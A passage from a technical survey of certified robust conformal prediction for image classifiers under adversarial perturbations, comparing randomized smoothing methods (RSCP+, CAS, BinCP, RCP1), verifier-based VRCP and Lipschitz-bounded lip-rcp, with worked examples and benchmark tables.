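Cauchois and colleagues (2020) assume a limit on how much the distribution of test scores differs from that of the calibration scores, as measured by an f-divergence. They raise the threshold enough for the worst distribution within that limit, which is a similar idea to adding M. However, they estimate the limit from the available data, and clean data contain no information about a future attack.

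Gendler and colleagues tested this on attacked CIFAR-10 images with four ResNets, one trained on clean images and three with noise. Coverage reached 90% only for the model trained with the most noise. For that model, their own method gave smaller sets with the score 1 − p and equally large ones with APS. A deployer could instead derive the divergence limit from the attacker's radius. According to Zargarbashi and colleagues, the sets could then be needlessly large, because the divergence condition is looser than the original limit on the attacker.

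## Computing the bound by adding random noise

For an ordinary deep network, nobody knows how far an attacker can raise a score. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem by replacing the score with its average over many copies of the input, each with different random noise added. Even if a small change to the input can change the network's own score sharply, the average changes slowly, and the noise alone limits how fast it can change. The deployer has to run the model but doesn't need to know its weights.

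### Why an averaged score changes slowly

The usual choice is Gaussian noise, which adds an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ to each number in the input. The scores have to lie between 0 and 1, as 1 − p and APS do.

Suppose the average score of "cat" over noisy copies of an image x is 0.30. An attacker moves x an ℓ2 distance r to x′, which moves the cloud of noisy copies by the same distance. If r is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds largely overlap, so the average can't change much.

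The exact limit comes from the score function that suits the attacker best, which is the one with the highest average around x′ among those that average 0.30 around x. It should be high on the noisy copies farthest out in the direction of the attack, because they are much more likely around x′ than around x. It is therefore 1 beyond a plane perpendicular to that direction and 0 everywhere else. Noisy copies of x land beyond the plane 30% of the time, so the plane is 0.524σ from x.

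With r = 0.125 and σ = 0.25, the attack covers 0.5σ of that distance. The plane is then 0.024σ from x′, and noisy copies of x′ land beyond it 49% of the time. An averaged score of 0.30 can therefore rise to at most about 0.49 for any network.

In general, if s̄ is the averaged score,

s̄(x′, y) ≤ Φ( Φ⁻¹( s̄(x, y) ) + r/σ )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse function. In other words, Φ⁻¹ of the averaged score moves by at most r/σ. On this scale, r/σ is the constant M that the deployer needs for raising the threshold.

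For a threshold of 0.65, Φ⁻¹(0.65) is 0.385. Adding 0.5 gives 0.885, and Φ(0.885) is about 0.81. A label now enters the set if its averaged probability is at least 0.19 instead of 0.35. If the cat image's averaged probabilities are 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, its set grows from {cat} to {cat, dog}.

The number of pixels doesn't appear in the formula, because only the noise along the direction of the attack matters. The total noise is still large. On a CIFAR image, σ = 0.25 gives the noise in each color value a standard deviation of 64 brightness levels, and the noise as a whole has an ℓ2 length of about 14, over a hundred times the attacker's 0.125. A network trained only on clean images does badly on such inputs, so networks used with smoothing are normally trained on noisy images.

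### The error from sampling

Gendler and colleagues built their robust method, Randomized Smoothed Conformal Prediction (RSCP), on this bound. It averages the score over noise, calibrates on the Φ⁻¹ scale, and adds r/σ to the threshold. In *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency*, Yan, Romano and Weng (2024) report that RSCP's CIFAR-10 sets average 2.1 labels with the score 1 − p. With the same averaged score and no allowance for attacks, the sets average 1.5 labels.

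The guarantee for these small sets is incomplete. The bound applies to the exact average over all possible noise. Nobody can compute that average for a deep network, so the deployer estimates it from a finite number of noisy copies. RSCP does not account for the error in this estimate, and the attacked image's estimated score can therefore exceed the raised threshold even when the exact average would not.

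The obvious repair is to bound the error of every calibration score as well as the test score. Yan and colleagues argue against this because if each of 10,000 independent bounds holds with probability 99.9%, the probability that they all hold is only about 0.00005. The deployer can reduce this problem by requiring more confidence in each bound. With the error bound used below, cutting the failure probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 million widens the margin by only about half.

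Their own repair, RSCP+, needs just two error bounds. It uses the estimate itself as the score. If every image gets its own fresh noise, the estimates for the calibration images and the clean test image are exchangeable, so the usual rank argument applies to them directly. Three further steps lead from the clean estimate to the attacked one:

1. The exact average for the clean image is at most its estimate plus a margin b, with probability at least 1 − β.
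2. The exact average for the attacked image exceeds the clean one by no more than the smoothing bound allows.
3. The estimate for the attacked image is at most its exact average plus b, again with probability at least 1 − β.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on the error of a sample average, gives b = √( ln(1/β) / 2N ) for N noisy copies. A label enters the set if its estimated score is at most

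Φ( Φ⁻¹(t + b) + r/σ ) + b

To account for the two possible failures, the deployer calibrates t at 1 − α + 2β instead of 1 − α. With β = 0.001, the level rises from 90% to 90.2%, which makes little difference when the calibration set is large. If t is still 0.65 and r/σ is still 0.5, the final thresholds are as follows.

| Noisy copies per image | Margin b | Final threshold |
|---|---|---|
| No sampling error | 0 | 0.81 |
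| 10,000 | 0.019 | 0.84 |
| 1,024 | 0.058 | 0.91 |
| 256 | 0.116 | 1.01 |

With 256 copies the threshold is above 1, so every set contains every label. Yan and colleagues got the same result in their experiments, which used 256 copies and budgets of 0.125 on the CIFAR datasets and 0.25 on ImageNet. RSCP+ on its own returned all 10 labels on CIFAR-10, all 100 on CIFAR-100 and all 1,000 on ImageNet.

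### Reshaping the score before averaging

Raising a threshold does little harm if few scores lie just above it. Yan and colleagues therefore transform the score to move most values away from the threshold. They compute the true-label scores of 500 extra labelled images and replace each new score by the share u of those 500 that lie below it. Then they pass u through a steep S-shaped curve,

1 / (1 + exp( −(u − 0.9)/T )), with T = 1/400.

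A score at the 89th percentile becomes 0.02 and one at the 91st becomes 0.98, so nearly every score ends up close to 0 or 1. (Their appendix calls for a large T at one point, because of an inverted formula. The small value in the experiments is the right choice.)

The transformation keeps the scores in the same order, so it would change nothing in standard conformal prediction. It matters with smoothing because the deployer transforms each noisy copy's score before averaging. The average is then close to the share of noisy copies on which the label fits badly. For clear cases this share is near 0 or 1, so a threshold in between can move without adding many labels to the prediction set.

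They also train the network for this method. Each training batch provides a small calibration set and a small test set. The training algorithm smooths the scores, chooses a threshold, raises it by r/σ, and adjusts the weights so that the prediction sets contain the true label and few others.

The average set sizes with a 90% target were:

| | CIFAR-10, 1 − p | CIFAR-10, APS | CIFAR-100, 1 − p | CIFAR-100, APS | ImageNet, 1 − p | ImageNet, APS |
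|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSCP+ alone | 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| With transformed score | 2.3 | 2.7 | 26.1 | 22.0 | 1,000 | 94.7 |
| With transformed score and robust training | 2.3 | 2.8 | 18.3 | 20.0 | – | – |
| With transformed score and Bernstein margin | – | – | – | – | 59.1 | 70.9 |

The transformation produced most of the improvement. The 500 extra labelled images it uses don't explain the gain, because RSCP+ alone still returned every label even with the same images for calibration. Robust training helped on CIFAR-100 but not on CIFAR-10.

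The Bernstein margin in the last row replaces Hoeffding's b in step 3. It depends on how much the noisy scores vary, and with 256 copies it is smaller than Hoeffding's if their standard deviation is below about 0.19. In the example above, a label that scores 1 on every copy is included under Hoeffding's margin, because 1 − 0.116 = 0.884 is just below the 0.890 it is compared with. Bernstein's margin is 0.070, which gives 0.930, so the label is excluded. With 1,000 classes, most labels score close to 1 on every copy, which probably explains why switching to Bernstein's margin helped so much on ImageNet. The deployer can't use this margin in step 1, because that would require noisy copies of the clean image.

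More copies also shrink the sets. On CIFAR-10, with the transformed score, the average set size fell from 2.29 labels with 256 copies to 1.95 with 1,024 and 1.82 with 4,096. The uncorrected method averaged 1.78, so with 4,096 copies the correction added only 0.04 labels, but each prediction required 4,096 runs of the network.

### Using more than the average

The worst function in the smoothing bound takes only the values 0 and 1, but a real network's score may take values in between. An average of 0.30 could mean that the score is 1 on 30% of the noisy copies and 0 on the rest, or 0.20 on half and 0.40 on the other half. If the deployer keeps only the average, the bound has to allow for the first case.

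CAS, short for CDF-aware sets, is the 2024 method of Zargarbashi and colleagues. It keeps the whole distribution of noisy scores. (CDF stands for cumulative distribution function.) The deployer picks cut points b₁ < … < b_m that run from 0 to 1, and records for each one the share p_j of noisy copies that score at or below it. An attacker can lower each share only to Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_j) − r/σ ). The average score under attack is therefore at most

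b_m − Σ Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_j) − r/σ ) · (b_{j+1} − b_j)

with the sum running from j = 2 to m − 1.

In the example with scores of 0.20 and 0.40, half the copies score at most 0.20, and with r/σ = 0.5 the attacker can lower that share to 31%. The attacker can't make any copy score above 0.40. The average can therefore rise to at most 0.31 × 0.20 + 0.69 × 0.40 = 0.34, instead of 0.49.

CAS also handles binary inputs, for which the noise flips each entry at random. Zeros and ones can have different flip rates, so that records with few ones still have few after the flips.

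To allow for sampling error, Zargarbashi and colleagues bound the error for every calibration point, which RSCP+ avoids doing. They divide a small total failure probability among the calibration points and the possible labels of the test image. Dividing it among the labels is more cautious than coverage requires. Only the true label has to enter the set, so only its bound has to hold.

The correction is hard to use on large problems. The original ImageNet experiments omitted it, so their guarantee holds only in the limit of infinitely many noisy copies. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski later applied it on ImageNet with 2,000 noisy copies per image and a 90% coverage target, and CAS returned all 1,000 labels.

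### Counting instead of averaging

The transformed score of RSCP+ comes close to a yes-or-no answer for each noisy copy. BinCP, short for binarized conformal prediction, makes this explicit. The method of Zargarbashi and Bojchevski works like this:

1. Fix a share of noisy copies, such as 60%.
2. For each calibration image, find the lowest cut-off that the true label's score meets on at least 60% of the noisy copies.
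3. Sort these cut-offs and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold.
4. Compute how far an attacker could lower a share of 60%. With r/σ = 0.5, this is Φ( Φ⁻¹(0.6) − 0.5 ), or about 40%.
5. For a new image, include every label that scores at or below the threshold on at least 40% of its noisy copies.

By the rank argument, there is a 90% probability that a clean image's true label meets the threshold on at least 60% of the image's noisy copies. When this happens, the label also meets the threshold on at least 40% of the noisy copies of any altered version of the image, so the prediction set for that version includes the label.

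Steps 1 to 3 take a quantile of quantiles, as Ghosh and colleagues' method does. But here the noise serves only to compute the bound, and step 4 covers the worst alteration in the ball.

The bound in step 4 depends on the 60% and not on any image, so the deployer computes it once and doesn't have to choose between calibration-time and test-time bounds. Lowering the required share from 60% to 40% admits exactly the same labels as keeping it at 60% and raising each label's measured share by the smoothing bound. The score can also be unbounded, because the deployer only checks whether it meets a cut-off.

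Counting needs fewer samples because the Clopper–Pearson interval is an exact confidence interval for a share. If a wrong label meets the threshold on none of 256 noisy copies, its true share is at most 2.7%, with 99.9% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality would give a bound of 11.6%.

Even 150 noisy copies are enough for useful sets. If each bound has 99.9% confidence, the 60% from step 1 becomes a lower bound of 47%, which an attacker could reduce to about 28%. A label then enters the set if the upper bound on its share reaches 28%, which happens when it fits about one noisy copy in six. This is far looser than the 40% required without sampling error, but it still excludes labels that rarely fit. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski divide the failure probability among all points and labels, so their rule is somewhat looser still.

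A comparison of BinCP with CAS on CIFAR-10 used 2,000 noisy copies per image, the score 1 − p and a 90% coverage target. The noise level was the same in training and in use.

| Noise σ | Budget r | CAS: set size | BinCP: set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.12 | 1.84 | 1.67 |
| 0.12 | 0.25 | 7.08 | 2.37 |
| 0.25 | 0.12 | 2.18 | 1.95 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.79 | 2.39 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 7.82 | 3.48 |
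| 0.50 | 0.25 | 3.27 | 2.84 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 4.22 | 3.52 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 5.71 | 4.29 |

BinCP's advantage over CAS is small when the budget r is well below σ and large when r is about twice σ. It also grows with the coverage target. At 95% coverage, with σ = 0.25 and r = 0.25, CAS sets averaged 6.7 labels and BinCP sets averaged 3.3.

The comparison with RSCP+ is less clear. With 2,048 copies, σ = 0.25 and almost the same budget, RSCP+ with the transformed score averaged 1.87 labels per set, slightly fewer than BinCP's 1.95. But Zargarbashi and Bojchevski point out that the RSCP+ experiments used 5,250 labelled images for calibration and tuning, while BinCP used 100 to 250. When they gave RSCP+ about 380 images in total, BinCP produced smaller sets.

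BinCP can avoid sampling when the budget is measured in ℓ1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute changes to all the numbers in the input. Levine and Feizi (2021) designed a form of uniform noise for this distance with few enough possible values that the deployer can go through them all and compute each share exactly. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski found that on CIFAR-10 this noise gave clearly smaller sets for ℓ1 budgets than Gaussian noise did.

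### One noisy copy

Even 150 runs of a large network per image are too many for some uses. RCP1, which Zargarbashi and colleagues published in June 2025, needs only one run per image. The deployer adds noise once to each calibration and test image, then follows the standard procedure with a stricter coverage target.

The method doesn't bound any score. It bounds the probability that the whole randomized procedure covers the true label.

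1. Noisy calibration images and a noisy clean test image are exchangeable, so the procedure has its usual coverage on clean images.
2. For one particular test image and a fixed threshold, let c be the probability that the true label enters the set, taken over the image's noise. This is an average of yes-or-no outcomes over Gaussian noise, so an attack can lower it only to Φ( Φ⁻¹(c) − r/σ ).
3. The value of c differs between images. The bound in step 2 is a convex function of c, which means that its average over images is at least its value at the average c.

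If the target is 90% and r/σ = 0.5, coverage under attack is therefore at least Φ( Φ⁻¹(0.9) − 0.5 ), or 78%. To guarantee 90% under attack, the deployer calibrates at 96.3%, because Φ( Φ⁻¹(0.963) − 0.5 ) is 90%.

The method does not estimate anything from samples, so it needs no correction for sampling error. The guarantee can be quite pessimistic because step 3 assumes the worst case, in which every image has the same c. If instead the true label entered the prediction set on every draw for 90% of images and on no draw for the rest, an attack within the budget could not reduce coverage.

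The guarantee averages over the noise, so it fails if the attacker knows the draw. The noisy image is then one fixed input to the bare network, and the smoothing bound doesn't limit what PGD can do to it. The deployer should draw new noise for each request, after the input has arrived, from a generator that an attacker can't predict. The guarantee also covers only one draw, so an attacker can get around it by submitting the same image many times and keeping the most harmful answer.

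The sampled versions of RSCP+, CAS and BinCP need the same precaution. The proofs of their error bounds assume that the attacker chooses the altered image without knowing the noise. An attacker who does know the noise gains less from it when there are thousands of noisy copies, but the proofs don't cover that case.

Zargarbashi and colleagues compared RCP1 with BinCP at small numbers of copies. For CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, r = 0.25 and a 90% target, their figures, together with the earlier BinCP result for 2,000 copies, give these set sizes:

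| Method | Noisy copies per image | Set size |
|---|---|---|
| RCP1 | 1 | 4.2 |
| BinCP | 60 | 10 |
| BinCP | 70 | 4.2 |
| BinCP | 100 | 3.5 |
| BinCP | 150 | 3.1 |
| BinCP | 200 | 2.9 |
| BinCP | 2,000 | 2.4 |

RCP1 with one copy does as well here as BinCP with 70, and BinCP returns every label with 60. At σ = 0.5, RCP1 with one copy matches BinCP with between 150 and 200. The claim that BinCP needs only about 150 copies, where earlier methods needed about 10,000, should be qualified. In the table, BinCP's sets are useful at 150 copies but still about 30% larger than at 2,000.

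On ImageNet with σ = 0.5, RCP1 sets averaged 18 labels for a budget of 0.12, 34 for 0.25, 98 for 0.50 and 275 for 0.75. At a budget of 0.25, 29% of the sets had five labels or fewer. RSCP+ needed 59 labels or more for the same budget and noise, with 256 copies per image.

Using a single copy saves running time. Zargarbashi and colleagues estimated the running times for 1,000 images on one H100 graphics processor, with a large pipeline that removes noise from each image and then classifies it with a vision transformer.

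| | 1 copy | 64 copies | 128 copies | 256 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 second | 1 min 9 s | 2 min 19 s | 4 min 39 s |
| ImageNet | 33 seconds | 35 min 30 s | 1 h 11 min | 2 h 22 min |

Nearly all of this time goes to running the networks rather than computing the bounds. At the same rate, processing 10,000 copies of each of the 1,000 ImageNet images would take almost four days. A deployer can use the time RCP1 saves to run a better network. The pipeline in the table is too slow to run on hundreds of copies of each image but practical for one.

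RCP1 has two drawbacks. The set depends on a single draw of noise, so its size varies more than with BinCP, and a user who submits the same photograph twice may get different sets. The stricter target also requires more calibration data. At r/σ = 0.5, the deployer needs at least 26 calibration points to exclude any label, more than the 19 in the running example. At r/σ = 1.5, the target is 99.7% and the minimum is about 370. The CIFAR-10 experiments had only about 200, which explains why RCP1 returned all ten labels for r = 0.75 and σ = 0.5. BinCP averaged 4.3 labels in the same setting with a similar number of calibration points.

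The same argument works for errors other than a missed label. Zargarbashi and colleagues applied it to street scenes, where the system marks pixels that might belong to a car and may miss at most 15% of the car pixels on average. Cars filled 5.4% of the image, and allowing for a budget of 0.06 enlarged the marked area from 8.3% to 11.0%.

### Choosing the noise, the number of copies and the model

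More noise makes r/σ smaller, which shrinks the allowance for attacks. It also hides more of the image, so the model is less certain and the sets are larger before the allowance is added. In the comparison of CAS with BinCP, σ = 0.12 gives BinCP's smallest sets for budgets up to 0.25. But with the APS score and a budget of 0.37, both methods returned all ten labels at σ = 0.12. At σ = 0.50, BinCP's APS sets for the same budget averaged 3.3 labels.

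The prediction set suddenly jumps to every label because the shares are estimated from a sample. At r/σ = 3, BinCP's required share falls from 60% to 0.3%. A label that meets the threshold on none of 2,000 copies could still have a true share of 0.3%, so the deployer can't exclude it. A deployer who expects budgets near three times σ should add more noise, take many more copies, or start from a share above 60%.

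Because the jump is so steep, it is safer to choose too much noise than too little. For a budget of 0.25, BinCP's sets grow only from 2.4 to 2.8 labels when σ rises from 0.25 to 0.50. The deployer can choose σ by comparing several noise levels on held-out data. This data should be separate from the calibration points, since choosing σ on those would break their exchangeability with the test point.

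The model should be able to cope with the noise that the deployer adds. These are BinCP's set sizes on CIFAR-10 for a budget of 0.25 and a 90% target, from Zargarbashi and Bojchevski:

| Noise in training | σ = 0.12 in use | σ = 0.25 in use | σ = 0.50 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 2.4 | 6.3 | 9.2 |
| 0.25 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 7.5 |
| 0.50 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 2.8 |

Training with too much noise adds about one label at most to the prediction sets, while training with too little can make them almost useless. CAS is more sensitive, and it returned all ten labels in the three cells of this table where the noise in use is above the noise in training. A network trained only on clean images is the extreme case of too little noise. A deployer who can't retrain such a network can put a denoising model in front of it, as the vision-transformer pipeline does.

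The number of copies depends mostly on the time available. With one copy per image, RCP1 is the only one of these methods that gives informative sets. With a few hundred, BinCP usually gives smaller sets. Its advantage over CAS and RSCP+ is greatest when copies or calibration points are scarce. With several thousand copies, the differences between the methods shrink.

A poor choice of noise level, number of copies or model makes the sets larger and raises measured coverage on clean images towards 100%, but the coverage guarantee still holds. With σ = 0.12 and r = 0.25, for example, CAS covered 99.7% of clean CIFAR-10 images with sets of seven labels. If the deployer skips the sampling correction or lets an attacker learn the noise, the guarantee no longer holds, and this is harder to notice because the sets stay small and coverage on clean images looks normal.

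## Computing the bound from the network itself

Smoothing works for any model because it uses only the model's outputs on noisy inputs. A deployer who knows the network's weights can instead calculate how far an altered input could move each output. This calculation involves no random draws, so it has no sampling error, and the deployer has no noise to hide from the attacker.

A verifier can compute the bound for a network that is already trained. Alternatively, the deployer can train a network whose outputs provably change slowly as the input changes.

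### Pushing an interval through the layers

The simplest verifiers take the range of values that an attacker can give each input and work out the resulting range at every layer. Suppose a tiny network has two inputs, x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.2, and the attacker can change each by up to 0.1. Then x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3. The first layer is linear and computes

u = x₁ − x₂

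v = x₁ + x₂ − 0.6

The highest u comes from the highest x₁ and the lowest x₂, so u ranges from 0.1 to 0.5. In the same way, v ranges from −0.1 to 0.3. The layer ends with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves the rest alone. The range of u stays the same, and the range of v becomes 0 to 0.3. So far, these limits are exact.

These ranges stop being exact at the next layer. If the network's output is u + ReLU(v), adding the two ranges gives 0.1 to 0.8. But u reaches 0.5 only when x₂ is 0.1, and v reaches 0.3 only when x₂ is 0.3, so the output can never be 0.8. Its true range is 0.2 to 0.6. Interval propagation ignores that u and v depend on the same inputs. Each further layer starts from ranges that are already too wide, so the limits get looser with depth.

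CROWN, a more precise verifier, expresses each quantity as a linear function of the inputs, so the x₂ terms in u and v can partly cancel. A ReLU isn't linear when its input can have either sign, so CROWN encloses it between two lines. In the example, ReLU(v) is at least v and at most 0.75 × (v + 0.1), which gives an output between 0.2 and 0.65. A slower variant, α-CROWN, adjusts the slope of the lower line to tighten the limits. The remaining error of 0.05 comes from a single ReLU whose input can have either sign, and a deep network can have thousands of these.

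An exact verifier can remove this error by treating v ≥ 0 and v < 0 as separate cases. The network is linear in each case, so the verifier finds the true range of 0.2 to 0.6. With k such ReLUs there can be up to 2^k cases, which makes exact verification impractical for large networks. CROWN's limits may be wider than the true range, but they are sound, meaning they always contain it, and the coverage guarantee requires only soundness.

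### From output limits to prediction sets

Jeary and colleagues' method, verifiably robust conformal prediction (VRCP), works with any sound verifier. It has a test-time version and a calibration-time version.

If a classifier uses the score 1 − p and the verifier shows that the probability of "cat" stays between 0.55 and 0.80 throughout the perturbation ball, the score for "cat" stays between 0.20 and 0.45. The test-time version compares 0.20 with the standard threshold. For a calibration image of a cat, the calibration-time version uses 0.45 as the score.

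Some verifiers bound the network's raw outputs, the numbers that enter the softmax layer. The deployer can then get an upper limit on a label's probability by applying softmax to the upper bound for that label and the lower bounds for all the others. This loosens the limit somewhat, because there may be no single input that produces all these values.

For numerical predictions, let l be the model's lower estimate and h its upper estimate. The score of a true value y is

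max( l − y, y − h )

which is positive when y lies outside the interval and negative when it lies inside. The highest possible score uses the highest l and the lowest h, because together they give the narrowest interval. Suppose the model predicts 2.0 to 5.0 and the true value is 5.4, so the clean score is 0.4. If the verifier shows that l can rise to 2.3 and h can fall to 4.6, the worst-case score is 0.8. The calibration-time version computes its threshold from these worst-case scores and then widens new intervals as usual.

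### Results on small networks

Jeary and colleagues' image experiments used very small ℓ2 budgets: 0.03 for CIFAR-10 (0.02 in one figure) and 0.02 for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. An ordinary image file stores brightness in whole steps from 0 to 255. If the pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1, an attacker with a budget of 0.03 could change at most 58 of a CIFAR image's 3,072 numbers by one step each.

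The networks were also small. The CIFAR-10 network had two convolutional and two linear layers and classified 76.5% of test images correctly. The CIFAR-100 network had one more convolutional layer and was 55.7% accurate, and the TinyImageNet network had six layers and was 29.7% accurate. According to Jeary and colleagues, exact verifiers become too slow for larger networks, and the other verifiers give bounds that are too loose to be useful.

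On these networks, VRCP did better than RSCP+, which returned every label on all three datasets even with 1,024 noisy copies per image. With the transformed score, RSCP+ gave informative sets for some random splits of the data and nearly useless ones for others. Here are its average set sizes, with 95% confidence intervals, next to those of VRCP's test-time version:

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
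|---|---|---|---|
| RSCP+ with transformed score | 8.4 ± 0.8 | 26.4 ± 9.7 | 90.6 ± 20.1 |
| VRCP, test time | 4.5 | 22.5 | 72.5 |

Only the CIFAR-10 difference is clearly larger than the uncertainty. The comparison also puts smoothing at a disadvantage, because the networks were not trained on noisy images. VRCP's sets varied much less between splits, which matters to anyone deploying a model with only one calibration set.

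VRCP was slower than smoothing on CIFAR-10, where computing the limits took about 0.5 seconds per image, compared with 0.09 seconds for the smoothed scores. On TinyImageNet, where Jeary and colleagues used the faster CROWN, the limits took about 0.20 seconds and the smoothed scores about 0.24 seconds.

A verifier can also handle ℓ∞ budgets directly. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.001, PGD reduced the coverage of standard conformal prediction to 87.2%. VRCP's test-time version had 94.7% coverage with 2.3 labels per set, and its calibration-time version had 93.1% with slightly larger sets. PGD had reduced coverage by almost the same amount within the ℓ2 budget of 0.03, but VRCP needed 4.5 to 5.0 labels per set there. This suggests the verifier's bounds were much looser for ℓ2. However, the ℓ∞ budget lets each pixel value change by only a quarter of a brightness step, so an attacker who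 had to submit an ordinary image file could not change anything.

The regression experiments used three simulated games in which several agents move around a plane. From the starting positions, the model had to predict an interval for the total reward over the next five steps. Jeary and colleagues attacked the inputs with FGSM, using ℓ∞ budgets of 0.01 to 0.04. These are the results for the largest budget, with a 90% target:

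| Game | Standard: coverage, length | Test time: coverage, length | Calibration time: coverage, length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | 74.5%, 0.49 | 98.5%, 0.86 | 96.6%, 0.81 |
| Spread | 76.8%, 0.61 | 99.1%, 0.99 | 97.7%, 1.05 |
| Push | 84.1%, 0.65 | 96.1%, 0.80 | 92.4%, 0.80 |

Both versions restored coverage, but their intervals were about 20% to 75% longer than the standard ones. The calibration-time version gave the shorter intervals in eight of the nine combinations of game and budget, the reverse of the result for images. FGSM takes only one step, so a stronger attack might have reduced standard coverage further.

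### Networks that cannot change quickly

If a network has Lipschitz constant L, its outputs for two inputs a distance r apart differ by at most L × r. A deployer who knows L can therefore bound how much the outputs change for any input and any perturbation budget, without running a verifier.

Finding the exact constant of an ordinary deep network is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for all networks. Multiplying the constants of the individual layers gives an easy upper bound, as *LiST* (2026) explains, but it can be far too high. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4. Together the layers leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1.

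Designers therefore build the limit into the network. Spectral normalisation divides each layer's weights by the largest factor by which the layer can stretch an input. In the example, each layer then has a constant of 1 but shrinks one of the two numbers to a quarter. Together the layers shrink both numbers to a quarter, so the true constant is 1/4, but the product of the layers' constants is 1, still four times as large.

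Orthogonalisation avoids this by constraining the weights so that a layer preserves distances instead of shrinking some of them. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) notes that the product becomes a meaningful bound when every linear layer has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere. A ReLU between the layers would discard negative numbers, so many of these networks instead sort the numbers in pairs, which keeps every value.

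Dividing an ordinary network's outputs by its Lipschitz constant would also give a constant of 1, but it would shrink the differences between the labels' outputs in the same proportion. The network needs large differences as well as a small constant, so Massena and colleagues train theirs with a loss that rewards wide margins between labels.

Their method, lip-rcp, uses the score

s(x, y) = 1 − sigmoid( (f_y(x) − b) / T )

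where f_y is the network's raw output for label y, and b and T are constants that the deployer chooses. The sigmoid is a smooth step from 0 to 1 whose slope never exceeds 1/4. If each raw output has a Lipschitz constant of 1, an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of ε can therefore change a score by at most

M = ε / (4T)

With ε = 0.03 and T = 0.1, M is 0.075. A standard threshold of 0.65 becomes 0.725, so a label enters the set if its sigmoid value is at least 0.275 instead of 0.35.

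Massena and colleagues also give a tighter version. The raw output can rise by at most ε, so the deployer can add ε to it before applying the sigmoid. In the example, the label then needs a sigmoid value of 0.285 instead of 0.275. A label therefore enters the set if its raw output is no more than ε below the calibrated cut-off, and the choice of b and T no longer matters.

The usual softmax score gives larger robust sets than the sigmoid score because it depends on all the raw outputs. Its bound must cover the case where one label's output rises by ε while every other label's falls by ε. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.03, one network averaged 2.38 labels per set with softmax and 1.72 with the sigmoid.

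Training takes somewhat longer, by 9.6% for the TinyImageNet network. Afterwards the deployer can store the layers as ordinary weights, so a prediction takes the same amount of computation as with any network of that size. But the constraint can reduce accuracy. One of the CIFAR-10 networks classified only 72.6% of images correctly, and its standard prediction sets averaged 2.07 labels, compared with 1.09 for an ordinary ResNet.

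The method also scales to ImageNet, where a verifier was too computationally demanding to run. With a budget of 0.02 and a 90% target, the sets averaged 111 of the 1,000 labels, coverage was 97.4%, and each image took 0.012 seconds. CAS, which returned all 1,000 labels in this test, took 7.9 seconds per image, but it used a different network, whose description doesn't mention training with noise. Sets of 111 labels are more informative than sets of 1,000, but still too large for most uses.

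### Auditing standard coverage with one run per image

A Lipschitz-bounded network also lets the deployer audit standard conformal prediction on a second held-out sample with little computation. If the raw output for an image's true label is 0.08 above the calibrated cut-off, no change with an ℓ2 length below 0.08 can remove the label from the set. One run of the network on each image therefore shows how large a budget that image is certain to withstand, and the deployer can use these results to calculate the share of images certain to keep their true label at any budget. With a verifier, the deployer would have to repeat the analysis for every budget.

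The audit also computes an upper limit on coverage under attack from the share of images whose true label could be in the prediction set for at least one input in the ball.

On CIFAR-10, Massena and colleagues got less pessimistic limits with their own network than with CROWN on a network small enough for CROWN to handle. The difference is due to both the networks and the methods, since a network trained for wide margins actually loses less coverage. They ran the same audit on ImageNet with 15,000 calibration images and 35,000 audit images. With this audit, the deployer keeps the small standard sets and learns how much coverage an attack could remove.

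### Choosing between the network's own limits and random noise

Published set sizes are hard to compare because most studies use different networks and budgets. The table below shows CIFAR-10 results with a 90% coverage target. The last two rows use a budget of 0.06, twice that of the others, so their guarantees also cover every change within 0.03.

| Method | ℓ2 budget | Network | Set size |
|---|---|---|---|
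| VRCP, test time | 0.03 | Four layers, ordinary training | 4.5 |
| lip-rcp | 0.03 | Lipschitz-bounded, 25 million weights | 1.7 |
| lip-rcp | 0.03 | Lipschitz-bounded, 10.7 million weights | 1.9 |
| CAS, 1,024 copies | 0.03 | The same 10.7-million-weight network | 2.3 |
| CAS, 2,000 copies | 0.06 | ResNet trained on noisy images | 1.6 |
| BinCP, 2,000 copies | 0.06 | ResNet trained on noisy images | 1.5 |

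The third and fourth rows give the most direct comparison, because Massena and colleagues ran both methods on the same network. Their own method, lip-rcp, gave smaller sets and took 10 seconds for the whole experiment instead of 2,615. CROWN ran out of memory on this network. But the comparison favours lip-rcp, because the network was built for it and they did not tune the noise level. With a network trained on noise, CAS gave smaller sets at twice the budget.

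Zargarbashi and Bojchevski report that BinCP's sets are less than half the size of VRCP's at a budget of 0.02. The VRCP figure they cite is for a budget of 0.03, not 0.02, but the last row of the table supports their conclusion. Much of the difference probably comes from the networks, since BinCP used a deep ResNet and VRCP used a four-layer network.

On ImageNet, RCP1 guarantees coverage at a budget of 0.12 with sets of 18 labels, while lip-rcp needs sets of 111 labels at a sixth of that budget. RCP1 also runs the network only once per image, so Lipschitz-bounded networks no longer have a clear speed advantage over methods that use noise. However, RCP1's guarantee is weaker in that it holds only on average over the noise. For CIFAR-10, Zargarbashi and colleagues report that RCP1 with a vision transformer gives smaller sets than VRCP and lip-rcp at their small budgets.

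Results for plain classifiers follow the same pattern. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* compares certified accuracy on ImageNet. Certified accuracy is the share of images that a model classifies correctly with proof that no attack within the budget changes the answer. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.14, smoothing with 2,000 copies reached 56%, while a method that needs one run and no noise reached 35% on a different network.

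Set size is only one consideration, however, and the methods also differ in what they require:

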